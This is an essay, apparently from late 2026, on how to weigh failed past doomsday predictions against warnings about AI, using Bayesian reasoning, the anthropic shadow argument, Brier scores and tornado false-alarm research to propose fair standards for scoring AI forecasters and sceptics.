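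An essay in Palladium makes the fullest case that past failed doomsdays weaken this one. It lists nuclear war, pollution, resource exhaustion, overpopulation and global warming, each of which many people expected to destroy civilisation, and remarks that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". If a society keeps producing such predictions whether or not there is a danger, its prediction about AI is poor evidence of danger. The same is true of a warning from the alarmist forecaster who misses 95 per cent of his dates.

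But the Palladium essay also contradicts Guo. It finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse in the late nineteenth century, when trains and electric light were changing daily life. The closest was the "coal question", the worry that coal would run out and industry would collapse, which interested few people besides intellectuals. According to the essay, popular predictions of technological doom began only after the First World War, when nearly every pundit in the West suddenly feared that the next war's weapons would end civilisation.

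Those pundits are hard to score. Their predictions count as failures because civilisation survived, but they expected weapons to become far more destructive, and some expected the bombing of cities. Both happened in the Second World War, within about twenty years, so someone who had taken them seriously in 1930 wouldn't have felt foolish in 1945.

### What twenty false alarms are worth

Laplace's rule of succession works for false alarms as well as for quiet years. Let x be the share of doomsday alarms that are real. Averaging x over all its possible values, with each weighted by (1 − x)^n, its probability of producing n false alarms in a row, gives the chance that the next alarm is real:

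∫x(1 − x)^n dx ÷ ∫(1 − x)^n dx = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

After twenty false alarms, the chance is 1 in 22, or about 4.5 per cent. Guo could fairly call that unlikely, but nobody would board a plane with that chance of crashing, and everyone is exposed to the risk from AI.

The formula never gives a probability of zero, however long the run of failures. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) gives the example of a coin that lands tails 1,000 times in a row. Anyone watching should become confident that the chance of heads is close to zero, but an estimate of exactly zero is probably too low.

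The 4.5 per cent estimate deserves little weight, because the rule starts by giving the first alarm a 50 per cent chance of being real, which is far too high. Suppose someone starts out expecting one alarm in a hundred to be real, as firmly as if she had already seen 98 false ones. Twenty more false alarms lower her estimate from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent. She has learned almost nothing from the list of failed doomsdays, because she already thought such predictions were nearly always wrong.

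The answer also depends on how people count past alarms. If the fear of modern weapons after 1918, nuclear war, pollution and depletion, overpopulation, and global warming count as five alarms, the answer is 1 in 7, or 14 per cent. Counting every preacher and pamphlet might bring the total to a thousand, which would lower the answer to 0.1 per cent.

All of these figures apply to an alarm about which we know nothing else, and further facts should change them. Suppose a real alarm is five times as likely as a false one to be shared by many experts in the relevant field. If many experts do share an alarm, the odds that it is real then rise from 1:21 to 5:21, and the probability rises from 4.5 to 19 per cent.

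A critic can use the same method to argue the opposite. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, answers an argument by Ryan Briggs. He replied in the comments that the claims about AI match messianic prophecy so closely that it is "at minimum an exceptional coincidence". If false alarms resemble such prophecy more often than real ones do, the resemblance should lower the estimated probability of catastrophe.

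### Which alarms resemble this one?

A reference class is the set of cases people compare with a new one to get a starting probability. To tell whether an old alarm belongs in the same class as the one about AI, it helps to ask whether anyone predicted the end of the world, whether experts in the field agreed, and whether people averted the danger by working on it.

Victorian doctors speculated in medical journals that the speed and jolting of railways drove passengers mad, and by-laws confined "insane persons" to a separate carriage. The doctors were wrong, but this doesn't count as a failed doomsday prediction because they were worried about mad fellow passengers, not extinction.

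Electricity is a worse example for Guo, because the danger was real. In 1889 New Yorkers watched a lineman named John Feeks die in a tangle of overhead wires, and they demanded that the companies put the wires underground.

Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, in 2008, a man in Hawaii sued to stop it, saying that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Specialists in all the relevant fields replied that there was nothing to worry about. Specialists have reached no similar consensus that superintelligence would be safe.

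The famine predictions support the critics better. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and nothing on that scale happened. Breakthrough Journal's *After Revelatory Environmentalism* describes the decade as dominated by such forecasts, and says some scientists expected city dwellers to need gas masks within ten years. Educated people made these predictions about their own time, with dates attached, and were badly wrong. The famine forecasts failed partly because plant breeders had developed much higher-yielding wheat and rice, which Ehrlich might have given more weight. But even he predicted mass death rather than extinction.

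Breakthrough Journal also has an example that closely resembles Lucy and the football. In 2007 Rajendra Pachauri, then chair of the UN's climate panel, said the world had five years to act, and in 2018 a UN report gave it several more. The essay quotes the critic Frank Kermode, who observed that apocalypse "can be disconfirmed without being discredited". But these were deadlines for action rather than predictions of when disaster would strike, just as a doctor who tells a smoker to quit within five years isn't predicting that he will die in the sixth.

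| Alarm | Did people predict the end of the world? | Did experts in the field agree? | Did work avert the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains | No | Some doctors feared madness | No; there was little to avert |
| Electricity | No | Yes, that bad wiring killed people | Yes |
| Large Hadron Collider | Yes | No | No; there was nothing to avert |
| Famines of the 1970s | No, mass starvation | Divided | Partly |
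| Nuclear war | Yes | Many did | So far, with some luck |
| Y2K | Rarely | Yes, that the fault was real | Yes |
| AI | Yes | Divided | Too early to say |

Nuclear war is the closest match to AI. Schliesser (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, points out that many of the people who developed nuclear and related technologies shared the apocalyptic fears about them. Something similar has happened with AI. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, recalls that a decade ago the people predicting extinction were a small group he found fascinating but didn't believe. He now reports that Dario Amodei has publicly agreed with an estimate of about 10 per cent. (O'Connell credits the number to Jacob Coxon, whose post didn't give one.)

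Nuclear war is also a poor example of a false alarm, because the weapons and the danger still exist. Few people have concluded from 81 years without a nuclear attack that the scientists were silly to worry.

An older case shows that experts can share a fear that turns out to be unfounded. According to Schliesser, one of the first open questions after Newton published his theory of gravity was whether the solar system was stable, and people worried that planets might collide. Mathematicians, including Laplace, worked on the problem for generations and found that the planets would stay in roughly the same orbits for a very long time. Experts stopped worrying because of these calculations, and nobody yet knows how to do the equivalent for AI.

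Critics can reasonably complain that this way of sorting cases leaves hardly any, and that someone who wants to escape a bad record can always find a difference between alarms. If nuclear war were the only comparable alarm and we counted it as a failed prediction, Laplace's rule would put the chance for AI at one in three, and nearly all of that would come from the rule's assumptions. But a longer list that includes alarms about trains isn't evidence about extinction either. Because so few past alarms are comparable, they can supply little more than a starting estimate, perhaps a low single-digit percentage.

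### Y2K and disasters that people prevent

To save memory, early programmers stored only the last two digits of each year, so many programs would have treated 2000 as 1900. Programmers had been fixing the problem for more than a decade by the time the newspapers noticed. Governments spent billions, a UN centre tracked each country's progress, and the United States and Russia worked together so that a glitch in either side's early-warning system wouldn't start a nuclear war. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the experts had made the problem up.

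They drew this conclusion from the wrong evidence. Suppose the danger was real and the repairs had a 95 per cent chance of preventing a disaster. The chance of a quiet New Year's Day was then 95 per cent, compared with 100 per cent if there was never any danger. The likelihood ratio is 0.95, so the quiet day is very weak evidence that the danger was imaginary.

To tell an averted disaster from a false alarm, we need to know what happened where nobody did the preventive work. With Y2K, programmers could test an unrepaired machine beforehand by setting its clock forward. Many programs failed, so the fault was real, but that doesn't show it would have brought down power grids. Sceptics point out that Italy and several other countries prepared much less than the United States and Britain and had few serious problems. An unprepared country might have had a 20 per cent chance of getting through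 unharmed if the danger was real, and perhaps a 95 per cent chance if it wasn't. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.2, which would lower someone's probability that the danger was real from 50 to 17 per cent.

The comparison between countries is imperfect because Italy also benefited from repairs that American software companies made for all their customers, and it may have depended less on old programs. Most likely, the Y2K fault was real, the repairs were worth doing, and the stories about planes falling out of the sky were exaggerated.

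People who credit safety work for the lack of an AI catastrophe so far should provide the same sort of evidence. They should name the harm the work prevented and show that it happens without the work, for instance by testing a model in a sealed environment with its safeguards removed. Otherwise, their argument is no better than the critics' argument that the warnings were wrong because nothing happened.

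Y2K offers limited reassurance about AI because people had evidence beforehand that the problem was being solved. Programmers knew exactly what the fault was and how to fix it, and governments were fairly confident before the date that the important systems would work. People have proposed plans for controlling an AI much smarter than humans, but experts don't agree that any of them would succeed.

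### Coffee, tobacco and lead

A Twitter thread listed past fears about coffee and suggested that fears about AI would look just as silly. In 2024, a blogger who shares the concern about AI mocked this argument as the "coffeepocalypse". He compared it to arguing that AI must be a kind of fish because somebody was once wrong to deny that halibut are fish.

His serious point was that one can just as easily list dangers that people worried about too little, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid OxyContin. A critic who wants to argue from past panics has to show that panics are more common than neglected dangers, and the blogger doubted that anyone had done so. (Even the coffee example is shaky. Kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolutions, and revolutionaries did meet in them.)

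To his credit, he noticed that his own side argues the same way. Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is another example of an eminent expert being wrong about what is impossible, but it doesn't help us judge whether superintelligence will arrive.

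The blogger's reply rebuts the coffee thread but not Palladium. Tobacco and lead killed a great many people without threatening civilisation, so they show only that people neglect ordinary dangers. The critics' best evidence is that no prediction of the end of civilisation has come true.

A post on another forum tried to defend past doomsayers by listing smaller harms they had predicted correctly. One reader objected that the author had picked the examples, and that doom predictions without any such foresight were far more numerous. Another replied that nobody needs an airtight argument to counter the mere impression that doomsayers are always wrong. A few correct predictions do refute "always", but nobody can work out a success rate from a list chosen to make a case, and the critics chose their lists the same way. A fair count would check every serious warning from a single year, such as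 1970.

### The alarms that nobody could survive to list

Even a fair count of past predictions of human extinction could not include one that came true, because nobody would be left to count it. Anyone who looks back is therefore certain to find that all of them failed, even if such predictions are usually sound.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, worked out how far this could mislead people. They had mainly natural disasters in mind, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Suppose that in every million years there is a probability P of an enormous eruption, and that humanity survives such an eruption with probability Q. Given that people are alive afterwards, the probability that there was an eruption is

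PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

With P at 50 per cent and Q at 10 per cent, this comes to 1 in 11. Out of 1,000 inhabited planets, about 500 would have an eruption, and 50 of those would keep their people. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, only 50 of which have an eruption in their past. If the survivors judged the danger by their own history, they would on average put it at 9 per cent instead of 50, too low by a factor of 5.5. The error grows as the disaster gets deadlier. For a disaster that always kills everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history.

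*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* applies this to doomsday predictions. Only survivors can notice that a doomsday preacher was wrong, so the post suggests that, for all we know, such preachers "may be great at their job".

Thomas thinks this overlooks half of the evidence. If the level of danger on a planet is known, the survivors' records do make eruptions look rarer than they are. But people on Earth don't know the level of danger, and their survival is evidence about it. Suppose that alongside the 1,000 dangerous planets there are 1,000 safer ones, where the chance of an eruption is 1 in 11 per million years. After ten million years, two or three of the dangerous planets still have people on them, compared with about 426 of the safer ones. Anyone still alive should be almost sure of living on a safer planet. In Thomas's analysis, the two effects cancel out, so the frequency that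 people find in their own past is a fair estimate.

Our existence depends on how dangerous the world has been, because very dangerous worlds seldom last long enough to produce people who can discuss the danger. The shadow argument is tempting because it resembles a familiar mistake. Someone who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes will catch only big fish, and would be wrong to conclude that the pond has no small ones. In that case, though, the size of the holes normally doesn't depend on what lives in the pond.

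Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who would have existed whatever happened on Earth and could have looked over to find it dead. When she sees that Earth has survived for a very long time, she can obviously infer that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows all the same facts about its history. They differ only in who they are, and it's hard to see how that could give either of them any evidence about volcanoes.

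In the comments on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, its author defended the argument with a story about an assassin who kills anybody about to toss too many heads. A survivor who knew about the assassin would know that her count of heads was biased. But if he kills people at their first head and she is still alive after twenty tosses, she has excellent reason to think that the coin hardly ever lands heads, because a fair coin would have given her only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving. If half of all extinction alarms were real, humanity would likewise have had about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving twenty of them.

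The dispute isn't quite over. Thomas relies on a contested view about when people should match their beliefs to known chances, and admits that this will be controversial. *Against Anthropic Shadow* also concludes that simple estimates from the historical record are probably fine, but raises the worry that it may have missed something, since many clever people accept the shadow. Still, Thomas has the better argument, so critics are entitled to count humanity's survival as evidence, but only about the dangers humanity has actually faced, which don't yet include superintelligence.

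Both sides can learn from disasters that fall short of extinction, because these leave people alive to record them. Suppose one alarm in five leads to something serious, and that ten out of eleven serious events are near misses or smaller disasters while the eleventh kills everyone. Even if we assume that people are alive to check, the chance that they would find twenty alarms without a single near miss is

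(0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 10/11))^20 ≈ 1.7 per cent

A record without near misses is therefore reassuring, even to someone who fully accepts the anthropic shadow. One commenter argued on this basis that the shadow matters little for asteroids and supervolcanoes, because scientists know of few, if any, that nearly wiped out humanity.

Nuclear weapons don't have a clean record. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. Anyone who counts nuclear war as a failed doomsday should also count the times it nearly happened. AI hasn't had a comparable near miss yet, since the break-ins of 2026 were much smaller events. That is mildly reassuring, but less so than a clean record for asteroids, because asteroids have been big enough to cause a catastrophe all along.

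## What would a fair standard for shifting predictions be?

Past doomsday predictions give only a rough starting estimate for AI, so people also need a way to judge current forecasters. A fair standard would not disgrace forecasters for missing a date, as long as they admitted the miss. It would also apply to people who predict that nothing much will happen.

### Write it down first

A forecaster should record in advance what she expects to happen, by when, and how likely she thinks it is. If she leaves one of these out, she can fill it in later in whatever way suits her.

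People often leave the predicted event vague. Zvi Mowshowitz lists six things that a "timeline" can refer to, including the arrival of an AI with some particular ability, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and the death of everyone. In November 2026 Eli Lifland wrote that he was very worried that humanity "might no longer be in control of our future" within three to twelve months. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for extinction, while others mean something milder. If companies hand most of their decisions to AI during 2027 and nobody dies, Lifland will have been right if he meant a loss of control, but wrong if he meant extinction.

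Words for probability are just as vague. In 1951 the CIA's Sherman Kent asked colleagues what odds they had meant when they agreed to call a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility", and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. Paul Christiano's "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months is at least as vague.

The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris made a prediction that is easier to check. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes him as seeing a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misaligned AI will have ended normal life, leaving people dead, enslaved or caught up in the resulting wars or bioweapon releases. The event loosely combines several outcomes, but anyone living normally in mid-November 2027 will know that it hasn't happened.

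### Score the probability, not the headline

The usual way to mark a forecast like this is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Low scores are better.

| Stated probability | Score if it doesn't happen | Score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
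| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

Shlegeris put the chance of a disaster during the year at 20%, so if the year passes without one, his forecast will have a squared error of 0.04. Newspapers may well report that an expert's prediction of doomsday failed, even though he thought all along that a disaster that year was unlikely.

A commenter on an effective altruism forum put the chance of doom at about 90 per cent if anyone builds AGI or superintelligence, and expected people to cry "wolf" if humanity survived. The commenter rightly pointed out that one-in-ten outcomes aren't that uncommon. A single survival wouldn't prove the estimate wrong, but it would bring a penalty of 0.81, about twenty times Shlegeris's.

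The Brier score also gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. If someone privately thinks the chance is q but announces p, the score she should expect is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can't change the second part, which comes from her uncertainty about the event. The first part is zero only if she announces what she believes. If she thinks 20 per cent but says 50 to get attention, she adds 0.09 to her expected score.

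The score on one forecast tells us little about a forecaster's judgement, and even ten can mislead. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes ten independent forecasts of 20 per cent, the chance that none comes true is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. A critic could then accurately quote ten failed predictions from someone who had made no mistake. The chance that none of thirty such forecasts comes true is only about one in 800, so that record would be strong evidence that the forecaster's probabilities were too high.

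Ten questions are also too few to separate her reliably from a scoffer who always puts the chance at zero, even though she is calibrated. If none of the ten events happens, her average score is 0.04 and his is a perfect 0. If one happens, they tie at 0.10. She beats him only if at least two happen, which has a 62 per cent chance.

Someone who scoffs at forecasts of extinction can never be proved wrong, because nobody would be left to score a forecast that came true. The scores therefore have to come mostly from other questions, such as what AI will be able to do and which smaller accidents it will cause.

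### Count the misses in both directions

A forecaster's record should include all her forecasts, including those where things went faster than she expected. Daniel Kokotajlo's August model, for example, gave less than a 4 per cent chance to the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues later inferred from METR's report. If METR is right, the penalty for that forecast is at least 0.92, one of the worst scores in the dispute. People who collect Kokotajlo's mistakes tend to leave it out because he erred by expecting too little.

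Mowshowitz argues, in the post where he lists the six timelines, that past predictive failures aren't important and that "What matters is what happens next." This makes sense for him, because he reads the evidence for a living. Most people can't do that, and a forecaster's record is one of the few things they can judge a forecast by. He also complains there that others should have changed their forecasts months earlier, which is itself a judgement about their records.

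### Rodney Brooks marks himself

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept one of the most thorough public records of his own predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to assess them every year until 2050. Brooks (2019), the first of these reviews, explains his method. In most of the predictions, he says that something will happen no earlier than a certain year, by a certain year, or not in his lifetime. He never edits the original post, even to correct typos. Instead, he copies its tables, adds comments and colours the dates to show whether he was right, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

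His eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), concludes that he was a little too optimistic overall, although he thinks many readers in 2018 found him very pessimistic. Some took great offence at his prediction that electric cars wouldn't reach 30 per cent of American car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5 per cent. He also predicted that AI's next big thing would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Language models emerged in that period, but he admits that he had no idea they would be the next big thing and was lucky with the date.

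In 2017, Bitcoin's price seemed insane to him, and he nearly predicted a date for its fall to $200, but he left the prediction out because he decided he didn't know enough about Bitcoin. Other forecasters could also leave out predictions about subjects they don't know enough about.

His method has some weaknesses, and they are instructive because he is so conscientious. He gives no probabilities, so nobody can work out a Brier score. A prediction of "no earlier than" can fail if something comes early but never if it comes late. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, Brooks calls his dates for people on Mars "wildly optimistic" and still expects to mark them as not wrong when 2032 and 2036 arrive. A sceptic who made only predictions of this kind could build up a spotless record while learning nothing about when things do happen. (He suggested in 2019 that he might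 give such cases their own shade of blue.)

Brooks also decides for himself whether an event has happened. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032. Many people who have ridden in a Waymo would say one already exists. Brooks replies that Waymo's staff can tell a confused car what to do, for example to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, so the companies haven't delivered what they promised. He introduced this sort of ruling, which he calls "hemming and hawing", seven years after making the predictions.

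In his defence, he had written in January 2019 that driverless meant no human in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". Whether advice from a control room counts as operating a car is debatable, and the person who made the prediction shouldn't be the one to decide. He had also predicted that 50 big American cities wouldn't have driverless taxis before 2028, and in 2026 he ruled against his own interest by agreeing to count Waymo's kind. Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and meant to double that in 2026, so he marked himself right 18 months early. He is probably correct, but forecasters should wait for the date, since otherwise they can choose to judge a prediction when it looks best.

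Keeping the original unchanged also matters. The 2026 table lists a first, restricted driverless taxi service as arriving no earlier than 2021, but the 2019 copy has 2022. The difference is presumably a slip, and anyone can catch it because the old version is still available.

### Give reasons for revisions and conditions for failure

A forecaster who changes her forecast should name the evidence that changed her mind. People can then check that evidence and expect her to change back if it turns out to be wrong. Lifland and his colleagues named METR's report as the biggest single reason for their November revision. If METR later withdraws its estimate, they should reverse most of that revision.

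It also helps to revise on a schedule. AI Futures Project tentatively planned an update every quarter. A forecaster who publishes only when she has news can keep quiet while the evidence is going against her. With a schedule, she also has to publish when little has changed, as AI Futures Project did in August, when it reported that its dates had hardly moved. In the same update, it admitted "huge weaknesses" in the old method. The forecasters didn't know what time horizon an AI would need before it could replace programmers, or whether any finite one would be enough.

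A forecaster should also say in advance what would count as failure. The blogger who asked Twitter for failed predictions of catastrophe did this by accepting a deadline of early 2035 for AI capable of disempowering humanity. The blogger thinks superintelligence is more likely than not by then, so missing the deadline would count against that forecast.

This is a good failure condition for claims that the danger is close. Meeting it would not refute the claim that such an AI would be dangerous whenever it came, so people who hold that view need a separate condition, perhaps about how increasingly capable models behave. Mowshowitz comes close to setting a failure condition for timing. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody slowed AI down and there was still nothing like a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028. This would be much more useful if he had given a probability.

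The same blogger gives worse advice in suggesting that the community would be less vulnerable to accusations of crying wolf if it made fewer and less specific forecasts. This would work, but only by giving the public less to check. The blogger's reason is better than the advice, because people can plan for AI that arrives by 2027 without claiming that it will, and plans for 2027 and 2028 would hardly differ. Mowshowitz likewise thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

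Sceptics have to follow the same rules. "AGI is decades away" needs a definition, a date and a probability just as much as "AGI is nearly here" does. A sceptic who expected models to still be failing at some task today, and was wrong, owes people an explanation.

### When a false alarm was worth raising

Unlike a forecast, which is either accurate or inaccurate, a warning is meant to prompt action, and it can be a good one even if nothing happens. A precaution, such as a limit on training compute, is worthwhile on average if the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss the precaution would prevent is greater than the precaution's cost.

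Suppose a flood barrier costs £10 million to close and would prevent £100 million of damage. Closing it is worthwhile if the chance of a flood is above 10 per cent. If the operators close it ten times and only one flood comes, they have spent £100 million to save £100 million. So up to nine in ten alarms can be false even if it was reasonable to raise every one.

This is why people should judge the forecast and the warning separately. An engineer who puts the chance of a flood at 12 per cent is right to have the barrier closed, and if the river stays low, her Brier score is about 0.01. If she tells the town the chance is 90 per cent because she fears nobody will act on 12, closing the barrier is still right, but she deserves the much worse score of 0.81. Someone can also make an excellent forecast of a 2 per cent risk and then demand a precaution that costs more than it's worth.

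Critics have two good answers to this. The first is that precautions are expensive, even one as simple as taking shelter. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion a year. If we value a life at $10 million, roughly as American regulators do, the warnings would have had to save 270 lives a year to justify that time, ignoring injuries. It's far from obvious that they did. The warnings then covered whole counties, and the National Weather Service has since reduced the time people spend under them by drawing them around the storm. People who propose rules for AI could learn from this, since a rule that covers a handful of the most capable models costs much less than one that covers every neural network.

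The second answer is that someone warning of a catastrophe can justify any alarm if she may assume any loss she likes. Eight billion lives, valued at $10 million each, come to $80 quadrillion, so a $1 trillion precaution would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 80,000. If she also counts all the people who might live in future, the threshold falls almost to zero. The man in Hawaii who feared that a particle accelerator would swallow the Earth would then have as strong a case as anyone else.

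The calculation also stops being useful for deciding what to do, because the other side can use it too. An enthusiast can claim that delaying AI would deprive trillions of future people of its benefits, and the calculation then implies both that companies should stop and that they should hurry.

So the size of the possible loss isn't enough to justify a precaution. A warner also has to support her probability with evidence that doesn't depend on how bad the outcome would be, and show that the precaution would lower that probability. Most people who warn about AI give probabilities of several per cent or more, and many experts agree with them, so they aren't relying on a tiny chance of an enormous loss. They still have to show that the particular rule they want would lower the probability.

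### Do false alarms destroy trust?

This way of judging warnings considers each one by itself, but a warning that looks worthwhile alone may do harm in the long run if every false alarm makes people less likely to heed the next warning. American tornado warnings are a good test of this, because there are many of them and about three-quarters are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. They found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share, a fairly ordinary difference between places, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and injuries by 14 to 32 per cent. They also found that false alarms mattered about as much as how early the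 warnings came, so forecasters couldn't save lives by catching more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms, or by reducing false alarms if that meant missing more tornadoes.

Later studies often found a smaller effect from false alarms. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 people in the south-eastern states and matched their answers to their counties' tornado warning records. The share of warnings that had been false in a person's county did not predict whether that person took protective action. Respondents didn't know this share and overestimated the warnings' accuracy. About 30 per cent of them lived in counties where no tornado warning in five years had been followed by an observed tornado. Oddly, people who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, as were people who believed that warnings were accurate.

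Other results that Lim and colleagues review are mixed. In one study, lowering the false alarm rate did not significantly affect whether people complied with winter weather warnings. Another found that both false alarms and missed storms lowered trust in the National Weather Service.

I'd put slightly more weight on the deaths than on the surveys, because people may remember taking shelter more often than they did. But a count of deaths can't show why people died. Places with many false alarms may have storms that are harder to read, and residents may have died for that reason, even though Simmons and Sutter allowed for the tornadoes' frequency and strength and for the length of the warning. False alarms probably do some damage to trust, but much less than in the fable, since people in Alabama still take shelter while the boy's village stopped listening altogether.

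Avoiding false alarms has its own drawbacks. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes how forecasters reduced false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before issuing a warning. Because their skill hadn't improved, they missed more storms and gave people less warning time.

No warning of an AI catastrophe has come true, which makes AI a harder case than tornadoes in one respect. About a quarter of tornado warnings do come true, and this reminds people why the warnings exist. Still, some movements, such as the campaign against nuclear weapons, have kept the public's attention for decades without their worst predictions coming true. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) suggests that agencies can limit the damage from false alarms by being open, which helps people trust both the message and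 whoever sends it. For AI forecasters, that would mean publishing their own failed predictions.

Wennerberg thinks the public disbelieves AI's "prophets of doom" because they sound too calm, which has nothing to do with missed dates. Evan Hubinger wrote casually about a more than 10 per cent chance of human extinction, and Shlegeris carefully qualified his 20 per cent estimate. Wennerberg would be "out of my fucking mind" at such odds and thinks most people would be too, so they conclude that the researchers can't mean it. By contrast, nobody doubts the sincerity of Stop AI's activists, some of whom have been arrested or have lived in homeless shelters for the cause.

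This is only an impression, but it seems right about how the posts come across. It's also awkward for the standard set out here, which asks forecasters for the guarded, numerical language that Wennerberg finds unconvincing. Another commenter on the forum similarly said that hedged statements rarely produce urgent political action. I don't think forecasters should respond by sounding more frightened. Patients believe doctors who deliver terrible news calmly, because doctors have a track record and usually recommend treatment that fits the diagnosis. Stop AI's sincerity also doesn't make its members the best forecasters in the field, because people can be sincere and wrong.

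### Four cases

| Forecast | Event | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* authors, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028 | 35 to 65%, if nobody deliberately slows AI down |
| Geoffrey Hinton, May 2023 | AI smarter than people | 2028 to 2043 | None for the range |
| An undated "soon" | Often unclear | None | None |
| A sceptic, April 2025 | No AGI, and AGI not imminent | 1 January 2030 | None |

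The *AI 2027* team does best. If the AI it describes hasn't arrived by the start of 2028, the team members' scores, where lower is better, will range from 0.12 for the one who gave 35 per cent to 0.42 for the one who gave 65. A sceptic who gave 5 per cent would score almost zero. If the AI has arrived, the sceptic will score 0.90. The team still needs to define now what counts as a deliberate slowdown. If one happens, the forecast is void, and the team should get neither blame nor credit for it.

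The original scenario, *AI 2027*, should be judged differently, by the probabilities Kokotajlo and Lifland held. They introduced it as a concrete story about which they were "highly uncertain", and hoped that it would "rhyme with reality". A story with twenty independent steps, each 80 per cent likely, has about a 1 per cent chance of coming true in full, so one wrong detail proves very little. Both gave AGI less than an even chance of arriving by the end of 2027, so if it doesn't, each will have a Brier score below 0.25 on that forecast. Treating the title as a promise would give them the worst possible score, 1.

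AI Futures Project also made shorter-term predictions and graded them, and in January 2026 it invited readers to forecast that year's benchmark scores, company revenues and public opinion. Predictions like these build a track record much faster than predictions about when superintelligence will arrive.

Hinton said he gave his range without much confidence, but he attached no probability to it. If he meant a 70 per cent chance of AI smarter than people by 2043, and it hasn't come by then, his penalty under the Brier score will be 0.49. In a later lecture he gave a probability of 0.5 within 20 years. A 50 per cent forecast gets a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens, so on that reading the outcome couldn't count for or against him. He could fix this by giving a probability for each of several dates, such as 2030, 2035 and 2043. He would also have to choose a test for "smarter than people", since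 AI already beats people at many things and still fails at others.

Stop AI's claim that AI could start improving itself "any moment now" is an undated "soon". Such a claim can't count as a miss, and it shouldn't count as a hit if the event happens eight years later. It's best to ask the speaker what "soon" means. If the speaker won't answer, listeners should ignore the word and consider only the arguments that came with it. Christiano and Lifland were more specific, since both named a period of months, but neither gave a probability. They could make their warnings usable by adding one.

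The sceptic, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that on 1 January 2030 there would be no AGI and that it would "still not be imminent". Naming a date is admirable, and most sceptics don't do it. The first claim can be checked on that day, but the second can't be tested until someone defines "imminent". A prediction that there will be no AGI by some later date, such as the end of 2032, would be better. The post also gives no probability. Taken literally, it expresses certainty, which would receive a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, if AGI arrived by 1 January 2030. A 95 per cent forecast would receive 0.90.

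One of the author's reasons for doubting AGI by 2030 was that AI did badly on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that people find easy. Several GPT models had scored zero, and the best reasoning models had scored below 5 per cent. The author said in the comments that continued low scores over several years would show slow progress. But in September 2026 ARC Prize, which makes the puzzles, reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent on a newer set, where the best score in March had been about half a per cent. That reason is now much weaker, and the author should either give AGI by 2030 a higher probability or explain why the puzzles no longer matter.

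The author has been willing to do this sort of thing. When commenters objected to a comparison between AI progress and Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, the author left the sentence in place and added a dated footnote conceding that the comparison probably wasn't helpful. Another commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, which would require both sides to agree on an event, a date and the odds. The author's forecast most needs a definition of AGI, because without one the author could say that almost any system on 1 January 2030 isn't AGI.
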